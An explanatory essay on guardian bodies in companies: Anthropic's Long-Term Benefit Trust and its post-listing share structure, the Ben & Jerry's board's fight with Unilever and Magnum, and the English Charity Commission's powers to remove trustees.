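| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
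| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

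The "general vote" covers every matter put to shareholders as a whole, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. Anthropic warned in its filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of these votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

### The founders' share

New stock cannot dilute the founders' 50.1%. The founders also keep it if they give away nearly all their other shares, and each has pledged to give away 80%. If most of them cannot agree on how to cast the Class F vote, it is split in the same proportions as the Class A vote. The Class F vote ends once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

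Investors lost more from this change than the trust did. In 2023 Anthropic created a board seat for its later investors so that the board would always hear from them directly. Before the listing, those investors elected one director and common shareholders elected two. Shareholders now elect all three in a general vote, which the founders control.

The trust kept its four seats, but it shares control over larger changes with the founders. Changing a Delaware company's charter or merging the company ordinarily takes a board resolution and then a shareholder vote. The trust's directors can block the resolution and the founders can block the vote, so neither side can restructure the company alone unless the charter has an exception. These vetoes protect the mission if either side is careless, but they also prevent restructuring when the two sides disagree.

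Anthropic justifies the founders' share by saying they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article on KSL. They may well be, but two of them are the chief executive and the president, whose decisions the trust exists to check.

### The seat that makes the majority

Zinner reports that one of the four board seats the trust fills has an additional approval requirement. The listing also gave employees a say, through Class E, when the board's nominating committee rejects some of the trust's choices.

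If the company's side can reject the trust's candidate for the fourth seat, the trustees are sure of only three of the seven directors, and the rest of the board also has three. The founders can't fill the empty seat themselves, since only the trust can elect someone to it. But rejecting candidates can keep it empty, and the summer of 2026 showed that an empty seat can give the company's side control if the chief executive breaks ties.

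The nominating committee, which is told about new trustees in advance, is not independent of management because Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on it. Nasdaq, where the shares trade, normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder elects most of the board. The trust's power to elect most of Anthropic's board qualifies the company for this exemption and so allows Amodei to serve on the committee.

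The employees' vote gives the trust some protection, because the trust would lose only if employees took the committee's side. But at OpenAI in 2023, almost the whole staff sided with the chief executive against the board. A formal vote is calmer than a threat to resign, and if it is secret, employees can vote against their managers. However, most employees own shares that a cautious director could make less valuable. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, employees lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a competitor, so anyone who leaves for a rival in protest also loses their vote.

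### After the founders leave

Once the founders' share ends, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of similar size, and directors will serve three-year terms. KSL notes that companies once used such staggered boards to stop hostile takeovers, and that most large US companies have since switched to annual elections for all directors.

With seven directors, the groups would presumably have two, two and three members. The trust chooses four of the directors, and an investor who bought most of the Class A shares could replace the other three at one meeting only if they were all in the same group. The trust can remove the directors it chose, so the staggering should slow investors more than trustees.

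From then on the trust would be the most powerful body at Anthropic. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who covers AI, expects the founders to run the company until enough of them have left, and the trust to run it afterwards. The handover could be decades away. The trustees who take over will have been chosen through a long series of elections by earlier trustees, and a mistake in any of those elections will matter more than it does now.

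### Who can change or end the trust

The 2023 documents allowed three kinds of change, as Morley and colleagues explain:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on one.
- The trustees and the company's directors could agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the directors.
- A large enough supermajority of stockholders could make one without the trustees. The required size grew over time.

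The trustees lost the option of changing the trust by agreement with the directors in 2026, when the trust gained the right to elect four of the seven. Without that cut-off, the trustees could have chosen the directors whose consent they needed. They can still change the trust by agreement with the stockholders, but the founders now have most of the general votes. If an ordinary majority is enough, the trustees and the founders could rewrite the trust without the agreement of any other stockholder.

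Critics worried most about the supermajority override. Press reports in 2026 put the threshold at 85%, which also appears in an older version of the company's charter. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, quotes the older clause, which set two alternative thresholds. One combined the founders' shares with at least half of the earliest investors' preferred stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock. The other was 85% of the voting power of all shares entitled to vote generally, excluding the trust's own share and non-voting preferred stock.

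This clause was probably never the override. The post argued that the charter kept the Class T share in existence until the trust itself agreed to convert it, and suggested that Anthropic's public description referred to the trust agreement instead. In October 2026, loops similarly noted that the newer charter contained no way for shareholders to overrule the trust, and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust's own documents.

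Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can still overrule the trust after the listing. He may mean the vote on rejected candidates or a broader power. Anthropic also planned for the Class T stock ceasing to exist or passing to someone outside the mission, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", KSL reports. In that case, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose.

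It is uncertain whether the 85% vote also survived. The current rule can be checked in the trust agreement, which Anthropic filed as an exhibit with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October. The company's five classes of stock no longer include preferred stock, so at least the first of the two alternatives cannot have survived as written.

The old clause measured votes against all outstanding shares entitled to vote generally, so a shareholder who didn't vote counted as a no. If such a vote were held today and counted the same way, the Class A holders couldn't reach 85% without the founders, because together they have 49.9% of the general vote. The founders' share carries the other 50.1%, so the founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes.

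The founders also own an estimated 15% of Class A shares, or somewhat more. They hold about 240 million each, or roughly 1.7 billion in total. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund, which implies about 17 billion shares overall. Amazon, Google and the fund hold about a third of these as Class N shares, so there are at most about 11 billion Class A shares. The founders' stake matters if an override leaves their special share out of the count, as the old clause left out the trust's.

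| Situation | What an 85% vote would take |
|---|---|
| The founders' share counts | The founders, plus about 70% of Class A |
| The founders' share does not count | 85% of Class A, so nearly every holder except the founders, or fewer with the founders' help |
| The founders cannot agree, and their share follows Class A | About 85% of Class A |
| The founders have left and their share has ended | 85% of Class A, with no need for the founders |

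An 85% override would give outside investors almost no power over the trust now, because the founders could veto its use. They would have quite a lot of power once the founders have gone, though an override would still take near-unanimous support. The founders' veto would protect the trust from a hostile investor, but not from the founders themselves, who could seek support from the large funds that own much of Class A.

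The founders may also keep the votes on shares they give away. Rijo found two irrevocable proxies among the exhibits, under which Dario Amodei votes shares that belong to two charities.

### Who can sue

If the 2023 terms still apply, the company and groups of large, long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust. For now, the listing adds few stockholders who can do so, because the new public shareholders have only just bought their shares.

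Amazon, with 14.6% of the company's stock, and Google, with 13.4%, are more likely to qualify, if non-voting shares count as equity. Part of Amazon's stake came from notes that turned into shares only at the listing, which might restart the holding period for that part. Both companies also sell Anthropic computing capacity. Such investors might sue trustees who slowed the business down, but have little reason to sue those who approved everything.

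A member of the public who thinks the trustees are neglecting safety has no obvious way to take them to court. An attorney general would probably need a basis other than charity law, which California's attorney general used against OpenAI.

The listing did make it much easier to sue Anthropic's directors, as opposed to its trustees. Under § 367 of the Delaware Code, stockholders can sue over the directors' duty to balance profit with the public benefit only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price, 2% of Anthropic is worth nearly $30 billion, while $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. A small investment fund that cared about AI safety could now bring a case that only the largest investors could have brought in October.

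Such a suit would be hard to win. The Delaware Code protects a director's balancing decision if it was informed and disinterested and at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A board that received a safety report, discussed it and released the model anyway would usually meet that standard. The suit would be most useful for forcing the company to produce documents.

### What is still private

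Complaints about secrecy were fair until October 26, when the trust and founder agreements became public with the filing. In early October, loops had asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, along with a voting agreement that the trust was party to and that might have bound it to appoint particular directors. On October 22, a Wall Street Journal report, published in German by Bilanz, described the trust as opaque and its rules as undisclosed.

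Rijo's list of the exhibits includes a stockholders' agreement but not the older voting agreement. A private company's voting agreement usually ends when the company lists, so the omission may not matter now, though the older agreement would help explain how the trust's first directors were chosen.

Large parts of the commercial contracts are still blacked out. Anthropic withheld the revenue targets that part of Google's funding depends on, the capacity figures that Amazon's funding depends on, and several prices. These gaps may matter to the trust because a director deciding whether to delay a model needs to know whether the delay would cost the company its next payment, and outsiders judging that decision can't tell whether it would.

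The public can see very little of the trustees' work. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary by the trust, which gives the trustees a regular place to speak publicly. But there is no public record of how the trustees vote, which candidates they turned down, or what they did with the notices they received, and outsiders don't know whether they have ever elected a director over management's objections.

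### Whether the trust has any power

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, made the case that later critics have developed. It pointed out that a supermajority of stockholders could override the trustees, and that the enforcement terms apparently favoured the company and its stockholders over the trustees. Anthropic had not published the size of the supermajority or the trust agreement. If a few large investors could easily assemble the votes, the trustees would keep their power only as long as they didn't use it against those investors.

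Anthropic had partly answered this in 2023, when it called the trust an experiment and said that it wasn't yet ready to recommend it to others. The company wanted a failsafe because an untested body that nobody could correct would be dangerous, and it raised the supermajority required to use that failsafe as the trust's power grew. On this view, the override was temporary support for a new structure, to be used if the trustees proved incompetent or unreasonable.

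In 2024 the trust seemed to depend on the restraint of investors, as sceptics argued. Since the listing, it seems to depend more on the restraint of the people who run the company. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, and the public can't outvote the founders, so investors are in a poor position to end the trust. But the founders now have most of the general votes, a seat for the company's president on the nominating committee, and, with the employees' support, a way to overrule the trust. The seven founders created the trust and could have dropped it before the listing, so they probably mean it to last. That is reassuring about them, but a guardian body is most needed when the managers are wrong.

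Some critics object to the choice of trustees. Mowshowitz thinks that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees at the time of the listing were a health charity executive, a national security expert, an economist and a physicist, and none had made a career in AI safety, unlike Christiano. In their defence, trustees pick directors and don't test models, Bernanke has managed a crisis, and Stubbs has advised the government on security as a member of JASON, a group of independent scientists. But to pick directors, the trustees have to judge whether a candidate would recognise a dangerous model. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell, who aren't AI researchers either, so the company's own staff will have to explain the risks to both the trustees and the committee.

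Kahn reports that other critics think the trust and the founders have too much power, and complain that public shareholders will have little say over strategy. These critics and the safety critics can both be right, because the listing took votes away from investors but didn't give all of those votes to the trust.

The trust's directors will also face pressure from people who have no votes. Anthropic has about $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and about $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to Zinner. The company expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, so it could pay that first year's bill even if revenue were disappointing, but after that it will need money from customers. Under an agreement with the chip designer Broadcom, up to $42 billion of notes can cover equipment rent, at 9% interest,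 or 13% during what the contract calls a breach period.

Zinner adds that suppliers having such rights doesn't show that they have used them to put pressure on Anthropic. The contracts matter even if suppliers never use those rights. Four directors could vote to hold back a model for six months, and no supplier could vote them out, but the payments would still be due.

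## Ben & Jerry's and the argument over an investor override

Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, had a self-perpetuating board inside an investor-owned company more than twenty years before Anthropic set up its trust. The board lasted until the winter of 2025–26. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) use the board's collapse as their main evidence that guardians whom investors cannot remove may damage both the investors and the mission.

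### A board with part of a company

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used the business to promote progressive politics from the start. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and buyers became interested. Unilever, a consumer goods group, bought the company in 2000. To secure the deal, Unilever agreed to a board that would protect the company's activism.

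The merger agreement made Unilever the only shareholder but split control between Unilever and the board. Unilever chose the chief executive after consulting the board, and ran the finances, the operations and everything else the agreement didn't assign to the board. Unilever filled two of the board's 11 seats, one with the chief executive. The other nine belonged to "Class I" directors, who elected their own successors. Unilever could remove a Class I director only if a majority of the Class I directors requested it.

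The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the brand's integrity. It could block the chief executive's decisions on new products, product standards, marketing and the use of the trademark, and it allocated the company's charitable giving. It could not direct the company's money or staff.

Ronald Soiefer, Unilever's chief counsel at the time, stressed that the board was permanent: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The quotation comes from *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief that the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charitable foundation, filed jointly with the former Class I directors. The brief gives one side's account, but it has the most detail about the agreement and the later fight.

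For two decades the board and Unilever settled their disagreements in private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, and the board says its objection kept the plant open. The directors also resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards that excluded genetically modified ones. They sometimes considered suing Unilever but did not sue until 2022.

### The licence in Israel

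Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under licence since the late 1980s, and he also sold it in Israeli-occupied territory. From about 2014, activists pressed the board to stop those sales. Anuradha Mittal, who ran a nonprofit called the Oakland Institute, had joined the board in 2008 and became its chair in 2018. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

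The chief executive added a sentence to the announcement saying the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", but the board told NBC that this was not its position. Fried and Reiter point out that Israeli law forbids companies from discriminating between customers by location. A licensee therefore couldn't legally sell in Israel while refusing to sell in the settlements, so the directors probably couldn't end sales in the settlements without ending them in Israel too.

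Most of the backlash fell on Unilever. Several US states ordered their pension funds to sell its shares, of which New York's fund alone held $111 million. Zinger, the licensee who was about to lose his contract, sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by permanently transferring ownership of the business in Israel and the territories to him, including the rights to the Hebrew brand name.

Fortune (2022) reported that the board voted 5–2 to sue its parent company, Unilever, with both Unilever appointees voting against. The parties settled that December. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to give $5 million to human rights groups, which Mittal would choose with Unilever's consent. It later added $2 million a year for Palestinian almond farmers.

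### How Magnum emptied the board

The settlement led to a second lawsuit. Unilever rejected the first groups that Mittal chose, and in March 2024 an arbitrator ruled that it had acted reasonably. The directors sued in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had also blocked four statements about Gaza. They later alleged that it had also stopped an inauguration-day post criticising Donald Trump.

In March 2025 Unilever told the board that it would replace the chief executive, Dave Stever, who had cooperated with the directors. Unilever says he resigned voluntarily. Unilever also demanded an audit of the Ben & Jerry's Foundation and then stopped funding it, saying the trustees had resisted oversight. The Foundation says the audit found no wrongdoing. Greenfield resigned in protest that September, after 47 years.

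In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. The merger agreement still barred the parent from removing Class I directors, so within days Magnum changed the eligibility rules. Ben & Jerry's new bylaws limited directors to nine years, including years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining Class I directors had to sign Magnum's code of conduct, and they resigned instead. By late January six of the eight directors had left, and the other two had links to the parent company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

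According to the directors' brief, Magnum also refused to seat Chris Miller, a long-serving employee whom the Class I directors had nominated, and changed the quorum rules so that the board could meet with no independent director present.

Once all the Class I directors had left, nobody could elect a new one under the agreement's rule. Magnum said it would appoint an independent chair, who would then choose the others. That would let the shareholder shape the whole board, much as the choice of Taylor and Summers shaped OpenAI's.

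In August 2026 the company named three new independent directors with backgrounds in social and environmental justice, civil rights, economic equity and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*). Cohen argued that they had joined improperly, while a company spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). Their backgrounds suit the mission, but it is unknown whether they will defy Magnum.

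### What the court has decided

The former directors call the bylaw changes a purge, and the companies call them a lawful application of governance rules, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026). The directors argue that a rule disqualifying sitting directors in effect removes them, which violates the agreement's provision that the parent "shall not otherwise remove" a director. The agreement gives Class I directors one-year terms but sets no limit on re-election. Magnum argues that it amended the bylaws properly and that the directors gave up their right to object, apparently because they had accepted earlier bylaw changes in 2022.

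On August 21, 2026, Kevin Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan, dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth, mainly because the Class I directors and the Foundation had no right to sue on the company's behalf (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). Castel found the board's authority over the brand "in tension" with the limits on its power to sue, but he held that the agreement lists the board's powers exhaustively and that suing for the company isn't among them (Inklebarger, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026).

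The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules, and may sue on their own behalf over missed settlement payments. Magnum has replaced Unilever as the main defendant. No court has yet decided whether the bylaw changes broke the agreement.

The ruling is probably the most useful part of the case for people who design guardian bodies. The board had a veto over how the brand was used, but when the owner ignored it, the directors could not sue in the company's name. They had warned that such a ruling would leave their rights dependent on Unilever's "self-policing". An express right to sue in the merger agreement would have prevented this.

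In September Magnum filed counterclaims against Mittal, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Magnum alleges that she was abusive, appointed friends to the board over independent candidates, and channelled about $350,000 from the Foundation to the Oakland Institute. Her lawyer replied that Unilever executives had earlier dismissed some of these allegations as slander. Mittal had already sued Unilever for defamation in March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry’s Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026). The claim about friends is unproven, but if true, it is a clear example of a self-perpetuating board choosing people like its existing members.

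The case was still going on in December, according to *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (Brady, 2026). The Foundation said it would close by the end of the year because Magnum had cut its funding. Magnum disputes this account. The brand's sales had grown 9% so far that year.

### The case for letting investors remove guardians

Critics usually worry that guardians will do too little, because investors, founders and staff who own shares all push them towards profit. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen but argue that guardians may also do too much. A goal such as benefiting society is open-ended, so a company can't pay guardians according to how well they pursue it. Guardians who choose their own successors also answer to nobody. Nothing therefore stops them from doing something that costs investors a great deal and also sets back the mission.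 Fried and Reiter call this outcome "double trouble" and the chance of it "Ben & Jerry's risk".

Fried and Reiter's evidence is Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI's 2023 crisis. Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to end sales in the occupied territories, but Zinger ended up with a permanent right to sell there. Fried and Reiter know of only one other company, Anthropic, whose guardians can override investors and have a mission sharply at odds with investors' interests. They exclude Bosch and Patagonia, which have no outside investors, and Hershey, where they think the trust's mission and the investors' interests mostly coincide.

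Their remedy is a "kill switch", like the clause in Anthropic's 2023 terms that let a large supermajority of stockholders end the trust. Fried told Gioino that the clause restrains guardians "because they don’t want to be thrown out". He would expect guardians to back off if investors strongly objected to a plan, though they could still push the company in some direction within limits.

He also thinks designers should plan for successors who are less agreeable than the first guardians. Ben & Jerry's is a good example. Its first Class I directors had sat on the company's board before the sale. The ones who fought Unilever joined later, through elections in which Unilever had no part.

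Fried and Reiter's conclusion is mostly advice to investors, and it is more cautious than their examples. They concede that a kill switch makes guardians more likely to do too little, and they say they don't know whether the full protection OpenAI's guardians have from investors is good or bad for society.

### Did the directors get the opposite of what they wanted?

The harm to Unilever's investors was real but is hard to measure. Fried and Reiter put the fall in its market value at almost $10 billion over a very short period, but Unilever also published disappointing results around then. Gioino gives $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, when other things also moved the price. Fried and Reiter mention that Unilever's chief executive left during the dispute. The Reuters headline they cite refers to a "debacle" over the drug company GSK and to the arrival of an activist investor.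 Fried discloses that he has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

The harm to the mission is also less clear than "the opposite" suggests. If the board had done nothing, Unilever would almost certainly have renewed Zinger's licence and the sales would have continued, so the directors didn't cause the sales they had objected to. They did lose future chances to oppose renewal, because Zinger's ownership, unlike his licence, doesn't come up for renewal.

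Fried and Reiter also argue that a boycott was never part of the company's "historical social mission", which was about sustainability, philanthropy, and opposition to genetically modified ingredients and growth hormones in milk. If so, the boycott's failure did that mission little damage. The greater loss came later, when the board lost its independent members and the Foundation lost its funding. Unilever and Magnum made those decisions, though the directors helped to provoke them.

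The case also supports a nearly opposite lesson, that the board had too little power. Unilever edited the board's announcement, sold the Israeli rights over its objection and replaced a chief executive who had worked with the board. The directors could challenge Unilever but not stop it. Better enforcement rights might have forced Unilever to negotiate with the board before it settled with Zinger, instead of afterwards.

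### From ice cream to AI models

We can't tell from Ben & Jerry's whether a supermajority override works, because Unilever owned all the shares. It could have met any threshold, even 99%, and dismissed the directors by itself. A supermajority requirement restrains investors only when there are several of them and they have to persuade one another.

Ben & Jerry's was also unusual because it was a small part of a conglomerate, and its board could hurt a parent company worth far more than the brand. An AI lab's guardian body oversees the whole business, and the lab's investors know about the guardians when they buy. Before 2025, OpenAI told investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

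The largest difference is who a mistake harms. If an ice cream company's directors are too timid, the company keeps quiet about an issue on which many others are speaking, and if they are too bold, its shareholders lose money. If an AI company's guardians are too timid, the company might release a model that helps somebody attack a power grid, and most of the victims would own no shares in it.

But the methods that the owners used could work almost anywhere:

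- Unilever transferred the disputed business to someone the board couldn't control.
- Magnum changed the eligibility and quorum rules instead of dismissing directors.
- Both companies withheld money from an organisation that depended on them.

The OpenAI Foundation's approval rights cover the first two fairly well. Anthropic's trust is weaker on the first, since it is entitled only to notice of such transfers.

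### Who should have the last word

The people who designed Anthropic's trust also wanted an override, but they saw it as a failsafe for an untested design, whereas Fried wanted a lasting restraint on guardians. They designed it to become harder to use over time because they expected to need fewer corrections as they gained experience, and expected the stakes to rise. On this view, an override should be easiest to use while the guardians have little power and close to impossible to use once they control the company.

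Other critics think that any investor override defeats the purpose of a guardian body, because the body matters most when investors want something that would harm the public, and the override lets them end it at exactly that point. The 2024 forum post that called Anthropic's trust possibly powerless made roughly this argument. Academic critics doubt that guardians would resist investors even without an override. Fried and Reiter quote Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir, who call the influence of such directors "largely symbolic", and a Harvard Law Review note suggesting that a drift towards profit may be "inevitable". If guardians already tend to do too little, a threat of dismissal makes that worse.

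Fried and Reiter's practical answer is that few companies are likely to adopt guardians without a kill switch after what happened at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. A weak guardian might then be the only kind available. This prediction may be right about founders, but investors seem less worried. They were still putting money into OpenAI in 2026, although they cannot remove its guardians.

A third group would give neither guardians nor investors the final say, since the public elects neither. Toner and McCauley, who lost their seats on OpenAI's board in 2023, argued in The Economist in 2024 that AI firms must not govern themselves. OpenAI's settlement moves slightly towards public control. Fried and Reiter read it as letting the attorneys general intervene if the Foundation keeps company directors who act against the mission. Another option is to create an electorate, like the listeners who gained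 votes at Pacifica.

Both have drawbacks. Fisher's campaign against the Hershey sale shows how an election can affect an official's decision, and Pacifica's factions kept fighting after they could vote. Fried and Reiter also doubt that governments can keep up with AI, which is one reason they see some value in guardians inside the companies.

### Who makes the worse mistakes

Much of the disagreement is about whether guardians or investors are wrong more often. A simple calculation shows that other things may matter more. Suppose that guardians and investors have a serious dispute, and that

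- *g* is the chance that the guardians are wrong;
- *a* is the chance that investors remove them when they are wrong;
- *b* is the chance that investors remove them when they are right;
- *C* is the cost to everyone, including the public, of letting a wrong decision by the guardians stand;
- *R* is the cost to everyone of overriding a right one.

An override does more good than harm when *g* × *a* × *C* is larger than (1 − *g*) × *b* × *R*, which means *R* is less than *ga* / ((1 − *g*)*b*) times *C*. The table gives that limit for some invented values.

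| Chance that the guardians are wrong | Investors are equally likely to remove them either way | Lower threshold: *a* = 80%, *b* = 40% | Higher threshold: *a* = 40%, *b* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 9 | 18 | 36 |

An override is worth having in most of these cases if the two kinds of mistake are about equally bad, as they might be at an ice cream company. If wrongly releasing a dangerous model is a hundred times worse than needlessly delaying a safe one, an override isn't worth having in any of them, even when the guardians are wrong nine times out of ten.

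Fried would object that guardians' mistakes can badly harm safety too, as he thinks they did at OpenAI. A guardian body that wrecks a careful company may also leave the market to careless ones. That would make *C* much larger and the limit easier to meet.

The last column shows why the designers of Anthropic's trust might prefer a high threshold. A high threshold helps if bad decisions by guardians unite more investors than good ones do. That is plausible when guardians are corrupt or absurd, but much less so when they delay a model for six months, because the delay costs every shareholder money whether or not it was wise. A higher threshold then protects the guardians about equally whether they are right or wrong.

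There is little evidence of how often guardians or investors err. Fried and Reiter count three companies with such guardians, two of which have had a meltdown, though Ben & Jerry's board worked for two decades without an open conflict. Neither figure includes investors' mistakes, which are harder to see because nobody learns what would have happened if the guardians had stayed.

Magnum's bylaw changes are the closest thing to an investor override that anyone has used. Good sales since then suggest that the changes didn't hurt shareholders. But Cohen says the fight is about whether the brand "will continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with", and sales don't measure that.

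### Whether an unused override changes anything

Fried and the critics who oppose any override agree that an override would affect guardians even if nobody used it. They disagree about whether guardians would mostly drop reckless plans, as Fried expects, or necessary ones, as the critics fear.

The Ben & Jerry's case suggests that some guardians wouldn't give up either kind. The directors allege that Unilever threatened in December 2023 to dismantle the board and sue its members over a statement calling for a ceasefire in Gaza. They say that in February 2024 Peter ter Kulve, who ran Unilever's ice cream business, told Stever to fix the board: "I will get rid of them or fire you". The directors sued later that year. They may have stood firm only because they believed that Unilever had no legal right to remove them. But Stever knew that Unilever could replace him, and the directors say he kept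 working with them anyway.

The threat of removal probably has the most effect on guardians who care about keeping their seats. Those who care more about the cause may act anyway and lose their seats. An override could then change a guardian body gradually, as the bolder members leave and the cautious ones stay and choose the replacements.

No investor is known to have tried to end Anthropic's trust, and no trustee has publicly described dropping a plan for fear that investors would end it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the threat of an override has restrained the trustees or whether they have never wanted anything that investors opposed.

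## British and Danish regulators that can remove trustees

Investors who remove a guardian body have money at stake, and an attorney general who does so may be seeking election. England and Denmark give the job to permanent regulators, whose staff should have neither motive.

### What the Charity Commission can do to a board

The Charity Commission regulates about 171,000 charities in England and Wales, many of them run by trustees who choose their own successors. Most of its strongest powers become available when it opens a statutory inquiry, a formal investigation that it can start without meeting any legal test. The *Charities Act 2011* then sets out two grounds for action:

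- there has been misconduct or mismanagement in running the charity;
- action is necessary or desirable to protect the charity's property or to make sure it serves the charity's purposes.

The Commission can take a temporary measure on either ground, but it needs both to remove a trustee. It must also find that the trustee was responsible for the misconduct, contributed to it, or knew about it and took no reasonable step to oppose it.

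| Power | Test | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend a trustee | Inquiry, either ground | Up to 12 months |
| Add trustees to a working board | Inquiry, either ground | As the order provides |
| Install an interim manager | Inquiry, either ground | Until the Commission ends it |
| Remove a trustee | Inquiry, both grounds, personal involvement | Permanent, with a ban from running any charity |
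| Remove a trustee who is incapable, absent or inactive | No inquiry needed | Permanent |
| Appoint trustees when none are left, or when vacancies stop the charity from filling seats | No inquiry needed | As the order provides |

The last power in the table deals with freezing, but the Commission can also use it when a charity has only one trustee and needs more. It can therefore step in before a sole trustee picks all the others, but only if it finds out in time.

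The Charity Commission must normally give a trustee a month's notice of removal and consider any reply. If the trustee resigns after receiving notice, the Commission can still complete the removal so that the ban applies, according to its staff guidance, *Using Permanent Protective Powers*. American trustees who resign in a settlement, by contrast, are often free to join another board.

A removed trustee has 42 days to appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against government decisions. The tribunal decides the case afresh and can consider new evidence, but it gives weight to the Commission's expertise.

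An interim manager is usually an accountant or lawyer who runs the charity while the inquiry continues. The Charity Commission's *Where we appoint interim managers* (2013) says the manager usually takes over from the trustees completely and the charity usually pays. At the London Spiritual Mission, a spiritualist church, the interim managers' tasks include working out who the members are and admitting or readmitting people, according to Civil Society's *Interim managers appointed at unregistered spiritualist charity*. If those members elect the next board, the managers' decisions about membership may determine who governs the church afterwards.

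### The founder who did not resign

Vladimir Potanin, one of Russia's richest businessmen, set up a charity in England in 2005 and gave it about $100 million. He was its only member and could appoint and remove the trustees. On June 29, 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the British government put him under sanctions. Because he controlled the charity, anyone who handled its money without a licence now risked prosecution.

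The Commission opened an inquiry the same day. It barred the trustees from making any transaction, and Potanin from using his powers, without its consent. An interim manager took over on July 12. In September the Commission gave notice that it proposed to remove Potanin, and it removed him in June 2023. The First-tier Tribunal rejected his appeal in February 2026 (*Vladimir Potanin v The Charity Commission for England & Wales*, 2026).

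Potanin's misconduct was his failure to resign. The tribunal stressed that nobody suggested he had misused the charity's money. He argued that nobody had told him to resign, and the Commission had not suggested it when it met the charity's chair in April 2022. The tribunal answered that his duty to the charity's purposes didn't depend on a warning, and that he could have foreseen the sanctions and should have resigned as a precaution.

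The Charity Commission can remove an "officer" of a charity. Potanin was not a trustee, but the tribunal held that he was an officer because he had the power to choose the trustees. The ruling doesn't bind later tribunals, but it means the Commission can remove the person who controls a board's membership as well as the board's members. If Patagonia's trust were an English charity, the Commission could probably treat the founding family as officers too, because of its power over the trust's leaders.

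The rescue did less for the charity's work. In August 2022 the interim manager recommended that the charity close and give its money to similar charities, but Potanin wanted it to continue. The Commission had not yet decided whether it should close when the tribunal ruled.

### How often the Commission acts, and how fast

According to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-2026* (2026), the Charity Commission opened 69 inquiries in the year to March 2026, down from 112 the year before, and completed 68. About one charity in 2,500 faced a new inquiry. The Commission also issued 44 official warnings and used its power to disqualify trustees 25 times.

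The Charity Commission can take control quickly. In February 2026 it opened an inquiry into William Blake House, a charity that runs care homes, and on March 16 it appointed an interim manager (Charity Commission's *Charity regulator appoints Interim Manager to William Blake House Northants*, 2026). The charity owed more than £1.5 million in tax. Residents' families had tried to take it over the year before, according to Civil Society's *Trustees sidelined at indebted charity under investigation* (2026), so the regulator's response looks slower when measured from the first public alarm.

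Finishing an inquiry takes much longer. The Charity Commission's *Casework and registrations data* (2026) shows 185 inquiries still open at the end of March. At 68 completions a year, closing them would take nearly three years. The inquiry into Gilbert Deya Ministries, an evangelical charity, began in 2016 and continued after the charity's founder died. He had appealed against keeping interim managers there, and the tribunal dismissed his case posthumously in April 2026 (Civil Society's *Tribunal strikes out late charity founder’s appeal against regulator’s intervention*, 2026). Interim managers can therefore stay for a long time, as interim boards can.

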